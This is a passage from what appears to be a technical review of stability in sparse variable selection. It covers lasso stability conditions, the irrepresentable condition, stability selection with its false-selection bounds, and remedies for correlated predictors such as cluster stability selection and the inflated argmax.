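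Exact duplicates break the second condition, because a relevant variable predicts its own copy perfectly. This is how Smith and Thakurta can say that their result bypasses the no-free-lunch theorem. (They describe that theorem as a result about the selected set, although its definition of stability concerns loss.)

They also give a test that an analyst can run on real data. It checks that the excluded variables are well short of being selected, that the selected variables are distinct enough from one another, and that their coefficients are neither too small nor too close to an upper cap. If the data pass, adding or removing any single example cannot change the list. But with four selected variables, the conditions on the coefficients cannot all be met unless there are more than 256 examples, even in the most favourable case, and the breast-cancer data had only 144 patients.

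Changing $k$ examples also disturbs the data much less than collecting a new sample does. Two independent samples will give the same list if each one leads to the correct variables, which is a stronger requirement.

Similar results exist for other sparse methods. *Generalization Bounds for High-dimensional M-estimation under Sparsity Constraint* (2020) shows that a learner with a hard limit on the number of variables selects a stable set with high probability if the signals are strong enough. In *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, Mehta and Gray (2012) study a lasso that encodes each input $x$ as a sparse combination $z$ of dictionary directions $D_j$, and ask how $z$ changes when the dictionary changes slightly.

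Their answer depends on the margin. For an inactive direction this is

$$\lambda-|\langle D_j,\ x-Dz\rangle|,$$

the amount by which its correlation with the unexplained part of the input falls short of the level needed to become active. Suppose that all but $s$ directions have a margin above $\tau$, and that the dictionary moves by at most $\varepsilon\le\tau^2\lambda/43$. Then those directions stay inactive, and the code changes by at most

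$$\frac{3\varepsilon\sqrt s}{\lambda\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is small if some group of $s$ directions is nearly redundant. The bound tightens as $s$ falls, so here too sparsity works in favor of stability. A second theorem guarantees exactly the same active set, but it also requires every active coefficient to be larger than $\tau$.

These guarantees cover only tiny changes to the dictionary. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, the first theorem holds only if the dictionary moves by no more than about 0.0001. By comparison, two unit-length directions that just meet the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 are 0.77 apart. The theorem may explain why a slightly perturbed dictionary gives nearly the same codes, but we can't use it to predict whether dictionaries trained from two different seeds will. The idea of a margin is still useful, and it also applies to the TopK rule in an SAE.

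### Variables close to the cut-off

Instability is a matter of degree. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can greatly change the sequence of models it produces, from simple to complex. Changing a single data point can change which subset of variables of a given size is best, but it changes a ridge regression fit only slightly.

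We can see why when the predictors are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, because each method then adjusts the least-squares coefficient $b$ by a rule as simple as the lasso's. Best-subset selection keeps $b$ if its absolute value is above a cut-off $\gamma$ and drops it otherwise. Ridge regression divides $b$ by $1+\gamma$. The nonnegative garrote, which Breiman (1995) proposed as a compromise in *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote*, multiplies $b$ by $1-\gamma^2/b^2$, or by zero if that factor is negative. In the table, $\gamma=0.5$ and a new sample changes $b$ from 0.51 to 0.49.

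| Method | Coefficient when $b=0.51$ | Coefficient when $b=0.49$ | Does the list change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best subset | 0.51 | 0 | Yes |
| Nonnegative garrote | 0.02 | 0 | Yes |
| Lasso | 0.01 | 0 | Yes |
| Ridge | 0.340 | 0.327 | No, it always includes everything |

Like the lasso, the garrote removes the jump in the coefficient, which helps prediction, but the list still changes.

Breiman measures how much instability hurts prediction using the predictive loss, the extra error from choosing a model's complexity with limited data rather than an unlimited test set. In his simulations, the best model in the subset selection sequence was often more accurate than the best ridge regression model. But the model that subset selection actually chose still tended to predict worse than the one ridge regression chose, because noisy error estimates made the best subset model hard to find.

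A borderline variable is typically selected in some samples and not in others, without any other variable taking its place. More data usually helps. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.6, the cut-off is 0.5, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The variable is then selected in about 69% of samples. Four times as much data halves the sampling error and raises the share to 84%, and sixteen times as much raises it to 98%. If the true coefficient is exactly at the cut-off, the share stays at one half however large the samples are, and only a different cut-off will make the selection stable.

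### Correlated variables

More data can fail to help when an irrelevant variable is correlated with relevant ones. The relevant test is the irrepresentable condition. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* shows that, apart from a technicality, the lasso finds the true model with ever-growing data if and only if this condition holds. Let $C$ hold the correlations among the relevant variables, $c$ the correlations of one irrelevant variable with them, and $\operatorname{sign}(\beta)$ the signs of the true coefficients. Every irrelevant variable must satisfy

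$$\big|c^{\top}C^{-1}\operatorname{sign}(\beta)\big|<1 .$$

Smith and Thakurta use the same quantity for their second condition, but with a limit of 1/4.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are relevant and uncorrelated, each with a coefficient of 1. A third variable, $x_3$, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The correlations sum to $0.6+0.6=1.2$, which is over the limit.

The lasso wrongly selects $x_3$ because it shrinks the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which leaves part of each variable's effect unexplained. Both unexplained parts are correlated with $x_3$, so its correlation with their sum is 1.2 times that of either relevant variable, which is enough for it to enter the model. If one of the true coefficients were negative, the two contributions to this correlation would cancel ($0.6-0.6=0$) and $x_3$ would stay out. Whether the lasso selects $x_3$ therefore depends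 on the signs of the true coefficients as well as on the correlations between the variables.

With unlimited data, the lasso's coefficients in this example are as follows, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty:

| Penalty $\gamma$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

The lasso does not select the correct list, $x_1$ and $x_2$, at any positive penalty $\gamma$. For any $\gamma$ between 0.7 and 1.2, it selects only the irrelevant variable, $x_3$. Weakening the penalty brings the coefficients close to their true values, but $x_3$ stays on the list as long as the penalty is above zero.

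This failure is reproducible. Two laboratories with very large samples and the same penalty would both select $x_3$, and at a strong penalty they would select only $x_3$. Violating the condition makes the list wrong but doesn't by itself make it unstable. Instability is worst when the sum of the correlations is near the limit of 1. If both correlations were 0.5, for example, whether $x_3$ entered the list would depend on sampling noise.

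Near-duplicates are always close to that limit. The two IGFBP5 measurements in the breast-cancer data, for example, have a correlation of 0.978. In a linear regression where only one of them mattered, and neither was correlated with the other relevant genes, the sum for the irrelevant one would equal that correlation. The condition would hold, so enough data would single out the right measurement. But the irrelevant one would fall short of entering by only 2.2% of the penalty, so a small sampling error could reverse the choice.

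Meinshausen and Yu (2008) warn in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data* that the condition is easily violated. An analyst can't check it exactly, but can check it roughly by treating the selected variables as the relevant ones and computing the sum for each excluded variable. Excluded variables with values near 1 are the most likely to be selected in another sample.

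When repeated runs swap one interchangeable variable for another, the ordinary stability index differs greatly from the version that Sechidis and colleagues corrected for such variables.

If the selection is unstable because similar variables replace one another, it may be wrong to report a single list. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) considers four variables in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are near-duplicates, as are $X_3$ and $X_4$. A model needs only one from each pair, so there are four equally good models. The paper argues for reporting all four and naming the substitutes. Each model is still sparse, and the reader can see which choices were arbitrary. Degraux, in *Sparse Support Recovery with Non-smooth Loss Functions*, offers a related idea for signals with a little noise. When the selected set is unstable, a larger and therefore less sparse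 "extended support" can still be stable.

### A penalty that lets in noise

A list of selected variables may be unstable because it is too long. In *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, Nouraie and Muller (2024) measured how selection stability changes with the lasso penalty. They simulated data with 50 examples and 500 candidate variables, only two of which were relevant. At each penalty, they fitted the lasso to 500 random halves of the data and computed the stability index of Nogueira and colleagues. By a common rule of thumb, stability is poor below 0.4 and excellent above 0.75.

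The penalty with the lowest cross-validation error gave poor stability. Analysts often use a somewhat stronger penalty, the largest whose error is within one standard error of the lowest, and this gave poor to intermediate stability. The stability index exceeded 0.75 only with an even stronger penalty. This was true whether neighboring variables had a correlation of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

The instability came from irrelevant variables that entered by chance. The lasso selected each of the two relevant variables in at least 99.4% of the half-samples at all three penalties. If every run selected both relevant variables and an average of ten random ones from the other 498, the same index would be about 0.16. With an average of 0.5 random ones, it would be about 0.80.

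In these simulations, the sparser list was also more reproducible. Tuning the penalty for prediction produces a longer list, because a few useless variables with small coefficients do little harm to predictions.

Nouraie and Muller recommend the smallest penalty at which the index reaches 0.75. They prove that no other penalty is better on both stability and accuracy, provided that stability never falls as the penalty rises to that point and prediction error never falls as it rises further. They judge the gain in stability to be far larger than the loss in accuracy, although the two have different units and can't be compared directly.

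On two real data sets, no penalty brought the index to 0.75. One had 71 bacterial samples and 4,088 genes that might affect the production of vitamin B2, and the other had 120 rats and 3,083 gene probes. Nouraie and Muller instead used the smallest penalty whose index was within one standard deviation of the best. The index then settled slightly above 0.2 for the bacteria and at about 0.15 for the rats. No bacterial gene was selected in more than 60.6% of the half-samples.

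An analyst can therefore look for the cause of the instability by strengthening the penalty and watching the stability index. If the index climbs steeply while a few variables stay on nearly every list, noise variables were the main cause. If it stays low at every penalty, correlated variables or weak signals are more likely, and a shorter list won't make the selection stable.

### Keeping correlated variables together

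Changing the form of the penalty can deal with correlation more directly. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, combine the penalties of the lasso and ridge regression:

$$\lambda_1\sum_j|\beta_j|+\lambda_2\sum_j\beta_j^2 .$$

If two identical columns share a total weight of 0.9, the lasso term is the same for any split. The ridge term is $0.9^2=0.81$ if one column has all the weight and $2\times0.45^2=0.405$ if each has half. The elastic net therefore splits the weight equally, which removes the tie that the no-free-lunch proof relies on. Columns that are strongly correlated but not identical tend to enter or leave the model together.

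The elastic net produces a longer list than the lasso wherever variables come in correlated groups. Zou and Hastie describe the two methods as about equally sparse overall, so the list may be only slightly longer when the groups are small. The extra variables help a biologist who wants every gene in an active pathway, but they are a nuisance to someone who wants the shortest adequate list, and a serious one if each group has hundreds of members.

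### Favoring one variable from each group

Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, try to keep the list short. They rank all the variables before fitting and penalise the low-ranked ones more heavily. The penalty becomes

$$\lambda\sum_j w_j|\beta_j|,\qquad w_j=1-\frac1{r_j},$$

where $r_j$ is the rank of variable $j$. The top variable has a weight of 0 and escapes the penalty altogether. The second has a weight of 0.5, the tenth 0.9 and the hundredth 0.99, which is nearly the ordinary lasso penalty. The ranks come from Air-HOLP, a ridge-type method that takes account of the correlations among the variables. When two near-duplicates compete, the one with the better rank has a head start in every run.

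Nouraie and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated data sets, each with 100 examples and 1,000 variables. The variables formed five groups of 200, with within-group correlations of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Each group contained one relevant variable, and the true coefficients of these variables ranged from 3 down to 1. For every data set, they fitted each method to 100 random halves of the examples and computed the stability index. They also measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the relevant variables and few irrelevant ones.

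The Stable Lasso had a median stability of 0.75, while the ordinary lasso had the lowest median of the methods in the main comparison. The Stable Lasso was also the most accurate of these methods at every cut-off for how often a variable had to appear. It was more stable and more accurate than a group-based method, even though that method was given the true groups. When correlations were weaker, from 0.4 to 0.8, the Stable Lasso was still the most accurate and was the second most stable.

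One competing method shows why stability should be checked alongside accuracy. The adaptive lasso also uses weights, and in one version these come from an initial lasso fit to the same data. That version was the most stable method in the main comparison, but its accuracy was very poor, which means it consistently made the same mistakes.

The difference was largest in a data set with 60 mice and 22,575 genes, where the outcome was the level of an enzyme. The ordinary lasso's stability index was at most 0.054 at any penalty. The Stable Lasso's index reached 0.85, and it selected two genes, one in every half-sample and the other in 88% of them. Earlier studies using other methods had also identified these genes, which is some evidence that they are not arbitrary.

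The figure of 0.85 needs a large qualification, however, because Nouraie and colleagues computed the weights once, from all 60 mice, and reused them for every half-sample. Each run therefore used information from the mice it was supposed to leave out, and the ranking could not vary between runs. A gene with no penalty will be on nearly every list, whichever mice are in the sample. A laboratory with 60 new mice would have to produce its own ranking, and might put a different gene at the top.

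Their other results suggest that much of the stability comes from holding the weights fixed. Three versions of the ranking method gave almost identical stability. Even random weights often made the lasso more stable if they stayed the same in every half-sample. Nouraie and colleagues acknowledge that any fixed, unequal weights tend to make a method choose the same variables from a correlated group each time, and that badly chosen weights can make it select irrelevant variables consistently.

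The gains in accuracy suggest that the ranking carries useful information about which member of a group matters, because fixed weights alone wouldn't favor the right variables. To measure how reproducible the whole procedure is, an analyst would need to recompute the ranking inside every subsample before fitting the lasso. The mouse data also show that repeated subsampling doesn't by itself make the selection stable, since the ordinary lasso was run on 100 half-samples too and its correlated genes could still split the selections between them.

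## Stabilising a selection of variables by resampling

Stability selection runs a selector on many random subsamples, each containing half of the data, and reports only the variables that the selector chooses often. Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced it in *Stability Selection* as a way to improve existing selectors such as the lasso. An analyst can also use the results from the subsamples to compute a stability index.

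### The algorithm

1. Draw a random half of the rows, without replacement.
2. Run the selector on that half, at one penalty or at each of several, and record the variables it selects.
3. Repeat this many times. Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider 100 half-samples enough.
4. For each variable, compute the share of half-samples in which the selector chose it. With several penalties, take the variable's highest share.
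5. Report the variables whose share reaches a threshold $\pi$.

With the lasso and more variables than rows, this takes roughly three times as long as ten-fold cross-validation.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the method on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with measurements of 4,088 genes. They drew six genes from the 200 most strongly associated with vitamin production, then shuffled the measurements of all the others across the samples, so that only those six could still be related to production. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by selection share instead, the top four were all unshuffled. This test is easier than selecting genes in real data, though, because the shuffling also removed any correlation between the six genes and the rest.

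### A bound on false selections

Let $V$ be the number of irrelevant variables on the final list, $p$ the number of candidates, and $q$ the average number of variables that the selector chooses on a half-sample, counting every variable it picks at any of the penalties. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, for a threshold above one half,

$$\mathbb E(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, the bound on the expected number of false selections is:

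| Average selected per half-sample | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $q=28$ | 3.92 | 0.98 |
| $q=10$ | 0.50 | 0.125 |

A sparser selector gives a tighter guarantee because the bound is proportional to $q^2$. Selecting about a third as many variables cuts the bound to an eighth.

The proof for $q=28$ and $\pi=0.9$ goes like this:

1. The selector picks 28 of 1,000 variables on average, so it picks any given irrelevant variable with a probability of at most 2.8%.
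2. Split the data into two halves. They have no rows in common, so the chance that the selector picks the variable on both is at most $0.028^2=0.00078$.
3. A variable that appears in 90% of all half-samples must appear in both halves of at least 80% of the splits.
4. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean $m$ reaches a level $c$ with a probability of at most $m/c$. The chance of appearing in both halves of 80% of the splits is therefore at most $0.00078/0.8=0.00098$.
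5. Adding this up over at most 1,000 irrelevant variables gives 0.98.

The 2.8% figure rests on two assumptions. The milder one is that the selector does no worse than random guessing. The other is exchangeability, which means that the selector must treat all the irrelevant variables alike, so that each is equally likely to be chosen. This is true if the irrelevant variables are independent of everything else, but an irrelevant gene correlated with a relevant one is usually more likely to be chosen than the rest. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is "perhaps stronger than one would wish".

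They checked how much this matters by combining real predictors with simulated outcomes, which kept the real correlations and still told them which variables were relevant. One set of predictors came from the vitamin data and the other from a study of yeast DNA. They used 72 settings, with between 1 and 12 relevant variables and three levels of noise, and ran each setting 20 times. The number of false selections stayed close to or below the target of 2.5, far fewer than with a cross-validated lasso, while the share of relevant variables found was almost the same. (The values they give for $q$ and $\pi$ actually imply a bound of 4, by their own formula.)

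With other selectors, the number of false selections can exceed the bound. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) set the bound at one false selection and counted how many occurred. The average was 0.20 for the lasso, but 1.27 for the group lasso, which penalises predefined groups of variables, and 4.95 for SIOL, another method with a group penalty. The failures were concentrated in certain kinds of data. One type of data set averaged 12.95 false selections, while three others averaged less than 0.01. An analyst cannot tell from the formula whether their data are of a type that leads to such failures.

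### Weaker variables drop out

The bound limits false selections but doesn't guarantee that the list will contain the true ones. In the earlier example, a variable has a true coefficient of 0.6, the cut-off is 0.5 and the sampling error is 0.2. The selector picks this variable in about 69% of full samples. On half-samples, the sampling error grows to 0.28 and the selection rate falls to 64%, so the variable will usually miss a selection threshold of 0.9. To reach that threshold on average, it would need a true coefficient of about 0.86. If the analyst makes the selector sparser by raising the cut-off to 0.7, the required coefficient rises to 1.06.

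A variable whose expected share is close to the 0.9 threshold will still be selected in one laboratory and not in another, just as happens to a variable with a borderline coefficient in a single lasso fit.

Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, argue that stability selection often selects very few variables because its bound on false selections is too loose. An analyst who wants at most one false selection has to set a stricter threshold than necessary. Their version averages each variable's selection share over the range of penalties instead of taking the highest. They report that its bounds are orders of magnitude tighter and that it finds more true variables for the same target number of false selections.

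### The randomised lasso

Subsampling removes variables that enter by chance. It doesn't remove an irrelevant variable that the lasso picks every time because of its correlations with relevant ones, as happens when the irrepresentable condition fails. For this case, Meinshausen and Bühlmann add a second source of randomness. The randomised lasso uses the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_k\frac{|\beta_k|}{W_k},$$

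and draws new weights $W_k$ for every fit. In the version they analyse, each weight is either 1 or a smaller number $\alpha$, called the weakness. With $\alpha=0.5$, a random subset of the variables faces a doubled penalty.

The earlier example with three variables shows why this helps. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are relevant, and $x_3$ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.6 with each. With unlimited data and a weak penalty, $x_3$ stays out of the model only if

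$$\frac{0.6}{W_1}+\frac{0.6}{W_2}<\frac{1}{W_3}.$$

With all weights equal to 1, the left side is 1.2 and $x_3$ enters. If $W_3$ is 0.5, the right side becomes 2, and $x_3$ stays out unless $W_1$ and $W_2$ are both 0.5. When each weight has an even chance of being 0.5 or 1, three of the eight combinations keep $x_3$ out. It therefore appears in 62.5% of the fits, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ appear in all of them, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ and drops $x_3$.

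Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated this arrangement with 200 rows and 200 variables. Once the correlation exceeded 0.5, the ordinary lasso always included the third variable. The randomised lasso still selected the two relevant variables almost every time and the third much less often. In the vitamin data, with $\alpha=0.2$, it ranked all six unshuffled genes ahead of every shuffled one.

They also prove a consistency result. Suppose the threshold is close enough to 1 and the penalty $\lambda$ is above a certain minimum. Then, with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow, stability selection with the randomised lasso selects no irrelevant variables, and it selects every relevant variable whose coefficient is larger in absolute value than

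$$0.3\,(Cs)^{3/2}\lambda,$$

where $s$ is the number of relevant variables and $C$ is a constant. If all the relevant coefficients are that large, the list is exactly right. The theorem doesn't need the irrepresentable condition. A penalty that is too strong also does no harm beyond losing some weaker variables, whereas an ordinary lasso with too strong a penalty can select the wrong ones.

The theorem replaces the irrepresentable condition with the requirement that no small group of variables is close to redundant. Near-duplicates such as the two IGFBP5 measurements in the breast-cancer data make this very hard to satisfy. A low $\alpha$ keeps out irrelevant variables better, but it also brings the reweighted data closer to redundancy. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest values between 0.2 and 0.8.

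The Stable Lasso of Nouraie and colleagues uses the same unequal weights for every half-sample, whereas the randomised lasso varies the weights to find out which variables are still selected.

### Complementary pairs

The original theorem assumes the analyst uses every possible half-sample. A dataset with 15 rows has 6,435 of them, and one with 100 rows has about $10^{29}$. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, instead draw random splits of the data and run the selector on both halves of each split. Their bound holds for any number of splits, even one, and they recommend 50. The bound also doesn't require exchangeability or a selector that beats guessing.

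Let $L_\theta$ be the set of variables that the selector picks on a half-sample with a probability of at most $\theta$. If $\hat S$ is the final list and $\hat S_{\text{half}}$ the selector's list on one half-sample, then

$$\mathbb E\,|\hat S\cap L_\theta|\le\frac{\theta}{2\pi-1}\ \mathbb E\,|\hat S_{\text{half}}\cap L_\theta| .$$

Suppose the selector picks 50 of 1,000 variables, so the average selection probability is 0.05. With $\theta=0.05$ and a threshold of 0.6, the factor is $0.05/0.2=0.25$. On average, the final list therefore contains at most a quarter as many variables with below-average selection probability as the selector's own list.

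This bound, however, counts variables with a low selection probability, whether or not they are irrelevant. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that under the two assumptions of the original theorem, every irrelevant variable has a below-average selection probability, so the bound covers all of them. Without those assumptions, an irrelevant variable like $x_3$ can have a selection probability near 1. The bound then doesn't count it, and stability selection with an ordinary lasso will consistently report it. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) tries to exclude such variables by adding random noise to the predictors, at several levels, before each fit. It extends Shah and Samworth's bound to this procedure.

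Shah and Samworth also derive tighter bounds by assuming that high selection shares become steadily rarer among low-probability variables. In their simulations, the tightest of these bounds held in all but one setting, where the average was 1.034 against a target of 1.

They compared it with the original bound using data on 1,908 genes from 40 colon tumours and 22 normal tissue samples. In each of 128 repetitions, they held out 12 samples, ran the method on the other 50, and used the selected genes to classify the held-out samples. Calling every sample cancerous would be wrong 33.3% of the time. The target in the table is the expected number of low-probability genes on the final list.

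| Selector's list length $q$ | Target | Original bound: genes selected | Error | Tighter bound: genes selected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 28.4% | 2.3 | 17.3% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 21.7% | 5.1 | 15.8% |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 33.3% | 1.1 | 20.5% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 23.9% | 4.1 | 17.5% |

With the original bound and a strict target, the method selected almost nothing. The table also shows that a sparser selector can lead to a longer final list. Under the original formula, a target of 0.1 requires a threshold of about 0.67 when $q=8$ and 0.88 when $q=12$, so fewer genes pass with the larger $q$.

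### Setting the threshold and the penalty

Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 gave very similar lists. *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (Huang, Muller and Tarr, 2025) gives a simulated example in which the most accurate threshold lies outside that range. If the signal is weak or the sample small, even the relevant variables may be selected in only a small share of resamples, and a fixed threshold will miss them.

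They propose looking for a gap in the shares instead. Suppose the highest shares are 0.58 and 0.55, and the next are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09. A threshold of 0.6 selects nothing, although the first two variables clearly stand apart. Their algorithm sorts the shares, tries every way to cut the sorted list in two, and picks the cut for which two normal distributions with a common variance, one for each part, fit best.

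With many candidates, the long tail of noise variables can make the cutoff too low. Huang and colleagues therefore run stability selection a second time after pairing each row of predictors with another row's outcome. No variable can be relevant in the re-paired data, so the shares from this run come from noise alone. They discard any variable whose share in the original data is below the 95th percentile of these noise shares, and then look for the gap.

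A lower threshold weakens the original guarantee, which disappears at 0.5. With 1,000 candidates and a threshold of 0.55, the bound is 7.84 false selections for $q=28$ and 1 for $q=10$. This gives an analyst who expects weak signals but still wants a guarantee another reason to start with a sparse selector.

*Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) chooses the penalty with Nouraie and Muller's rule, which uses the stability index of the whole set of runs. This index measures how well the selections from different half-samples agree. Limiting the number of noise variables that reach the final list is the purpose of the separate bound on false selections.

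### Vote splitting

Stability selection can miss a strong signal through what statisticians call vote splitting. Suppose two predictors are nearly identical and both are strongly related to the outcome. The lasso tends to select only one of them on each half-sample, so each is selected about half the time. At a threshold of 0.9, stability selection reports neither, even though the lasso selected at least one of them on every half-sample.

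Drawing more subsamples doesn't help, because it only estimates each predictor's selection probability of one-half more precisely. The analyst can't lower the threshold to 0.5 either, because the bound applies only to thresholds above 0.5. A weaker penalty might allow both predictors to be selected together, but it also raises $q$, which loosens the bound.

Faletto and Bien, in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that this happens in a simple case where the outcome depends on a hidden variable $Z$ and, more weakly, on an observed variable $x_3$. The analyst sees $Z$ only through $x_1$ and $x_2$, two copies of it with a little independent noise. The selector picks the first two variables that enter the lasso as the penalty falls. As the sample grows, the expected share of resamples in which a variable is selected approaches one half for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 1 for $x_3$. Stability selection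 then keeps $x_3$ and drops both copies of $Z$, even though $Z$ is the stronger signal. The theorem covers only a narrow range of signal strengths, in which $Z$ matters just slightly more than $x_3$.

Their simulations are less restricted. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with 200 rows and 100 variables. Ten variables were proxies, each correlated at 0.9 with a hidden signal whose coefficient was 1.5. Another ten were weaker signals, with coefficients falling from 1 to about 0.32, and the remaining 80 were noise. Stability selection tended to miss all ten proxies and select the weaker signals in order of strength.

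At most list lengths, it was also the most stable method they compared, according to the stability index of Nogueira and colleagues. It was stable because it left out the most important signal, the only one that the other methods kept representing with different variables. Its predictions were worse than the lasso's at most list lengths. A method can therefore have a high stability index even though it omits an important signal.

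### Removing duplicates or selecting clusters

The simplest remedy is to drop all but one of each group of similar variables before starting. Schemet and colleagues consider this for the breast-cancer data, and point out that it changes the set of candidates. It also requires a separate correlation cut-off. PRC1, the gene they reselected most often, has correlations of 0.830 with NUSAP1 and 0.818 with CENPA. A cut-off of 0.9 would group the two IGFBP5 measurements together but leave PRC1 ungrouped, while a cut-off of 0.8 would also group PRC1 with NUSAP1 and CENPA.

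Faletto and Bien keep every variable but count selections by cluster. The analyst divides the variables into clusters, and a cluster counts as selected in a resample if the selector picks at least one of its members. If the selector picks each of two near-duplicates in half the resamples, and rarely picks both together, their cluster is selected in nearly all of them. Shah and Samworth's bound also applies to clusters.

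The analyst still has to decide what to report from a selected cluster. Faletto and Bien offer three choices:

- the simple average of all its members
- an average that weights each member by its selection share
- only the member with the highest share, which they call the sparse version

Averaging helps prediction because the noise in different proxies partly cancels. Suppose the hidden variable has variance 1 and each proxy adds independent noise with variance 0.25. By their formula, the best model with one proxy leaves 20% of the hidden variable's contribution unexplained. Averaging two proxies leaves 11%, and averaging ten leaves 2.4%.

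In the simulation with ten proxies, the sparse version was more stable than the lasso and predicted better, but the averages did better still on both. The averages always include the whole cluster, while the sparse version uses only one member, which can change with the data. Faletto and Bien conclude that sparsity reduces both predictive accuracy and stability.

How large that loss looks depends on what counts as one item. They count an average as one item because it has one coefficient, and acknowledge that this gives averages an unfair advantage at a given model size. Someone who has to measure all ten proxies in an average would count ten items.

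The pattern was similar in a real data set on the flowering time of 1,058 strains of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. The candidates were 1,000 genetic markers, and neighbouring markers tend to be strongly correlated. Across 100 random splits of the data, the two averaging versions were the most stable methods at the list lengths that gave the best predictions, about 20 to 35 items.

### Returning several lists

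Clusters summarise the alternatives but don't show which combinations of variables make a good model. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (Adrian, Soloff and Willett, 2025) describes a method that returns several complete lists of variables when the data can't distinguish between them.

In their example, the outcome is $x_1+x_3$ plus noise. The variable $x_2$ nearly duplicates $x_1$, and $x_4$ and $x_5$ nearly duplicate $x_3$. A sparse model needs one variable from each group, so six pairs are about equally good. If the selector picks each pair equally often, it selects $x_1$ and $x_2$ half the time each, and the other three variables a third of the time each. Stability selection then reports none of the variables at a high threshold and all five at a low one, which wrongly suggests a model with five variables.

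The method of Adrian and colleagues has two steps:

1. Run the selector on many subsamples (a technique called bagging) and give each complete list a weight equal to the share of subsamples that produced it.
2. Return every list that a small change in the weights could put clearly in the lead. They call this rule the inflated argmax, and a parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the change.

When only two lists are in contention, the rule returns both if their weights differ by less than $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$, and otherwise only the one with the larger weight. In the example with six equal pairs, the rule returns all six if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, and the analyst can report them as "$x_1$ or $x_2$, together with one of $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$".

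Adrian and colleagues count a result as stable if at least one of its lists is returned again when one row of data is removed. They tested this on measurements of 11 proteins in 759 cells, using a version of the lasso that draws a graph of which proteins are directly related. They removed each cell in turn and measured instability as the share of removals after which none of the original graphs was returned.

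| Method | Instability | Average number of graphs |
|---|---|---|
| One fit to all the data | 0.453 | 1 |
| Most frequent graph over 10,000 subsamples | 0.112 | 1 |
| Stability selection with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.013 | 1 |
| Two most frequent graphs | 0.008 | 2 |
| Inflated argmax with $\varepsilon=0.02$ | 0.008 | 1.58 |

Removing just one of the 759 cells changed the graph from a single fit in nearly half of cases. The two most frequent graphs over the subsamples had weights of 9.31% and 8.54% and differed by one connection, so a biologist who sees both knows which connection needs another experiment. However, stability selection did almost as well on these data with a single graph.

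The method also comes with a theorem that bounds the instability for any selector and any data:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(1-\frac1{|M|}\right)\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}+\frac{16e^2}{B}\right),$$

where $|M|$ is the number of possible lists, $n$ the number of rows, $\rho$ the share of rows in each subsample and $B$ the number of subsamples. In the protein experiment, each subsample had 700 of the 759 cells, which gives a bound of about 69. Instability can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings, and the case for the method there rests on the measured results. An analyst who wants a real guarantee needs smaller subsamples, more of them and a larger $\varepsilon$, which will usually mean more lists.

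Whole lists also repeat much less often than single variables, as the breast-cancer simulations showed. When no list has a clear lead, the inflated argmax may return too many lists for anyone to read. The theorem covers only the removal of a single row, not a new sample.

### Comparing the subspaces that variables span

In *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, Zhang, Bien and Taeb avoid defining clusters in advance by replacing each selected list of variables with the subspace it spans. This subspace contains all the predictions that a linear model could make from those variables. Two lists with no variable in common can span almost the same subspace.

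The stability of a single variable is then the average, over the half-samples, of the squared cosine of the angle between the variable and the selected subspace. The squared cosine is 1 for a half-sample in which the selector chose the variable, and close to 1 if it chose a near-duplicate. Suppose the selector picks IGFBP5 in half of the half-samples and IGFBP5.1 in the other half, and the other selected genes are uncorrelated with both. Each has a selection share of 0.5 but a subspace stability of $(1+0.978^2)/2=0.978$, because their correlation is 0.978.

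For a list $S$, the measure uses the direction within its subspace that the runs support least:

$$\pi(S)=\min_{z\in\operatorname{span}(X_S)}\ \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos^2\angle\big(z,\operatorname{span}(X_{\hat S_b})\big),$$

where $\hat S_b$ is the list from half-sample $b$. This prevents redundant variables from entering together. A list with both IGFBP5 measurements would have a stability of only $(1-0.978)/2=0.011$, because their common part is stable but the small difference between them is not.

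The algorithm starts with an empty list and adds variables in random order as long as the stability of the whole list stays above a threshold. Repeating it with different random orders gives several stable lists. If the variables are uncorrelated, the procedure reduces to ordinary stability selection.

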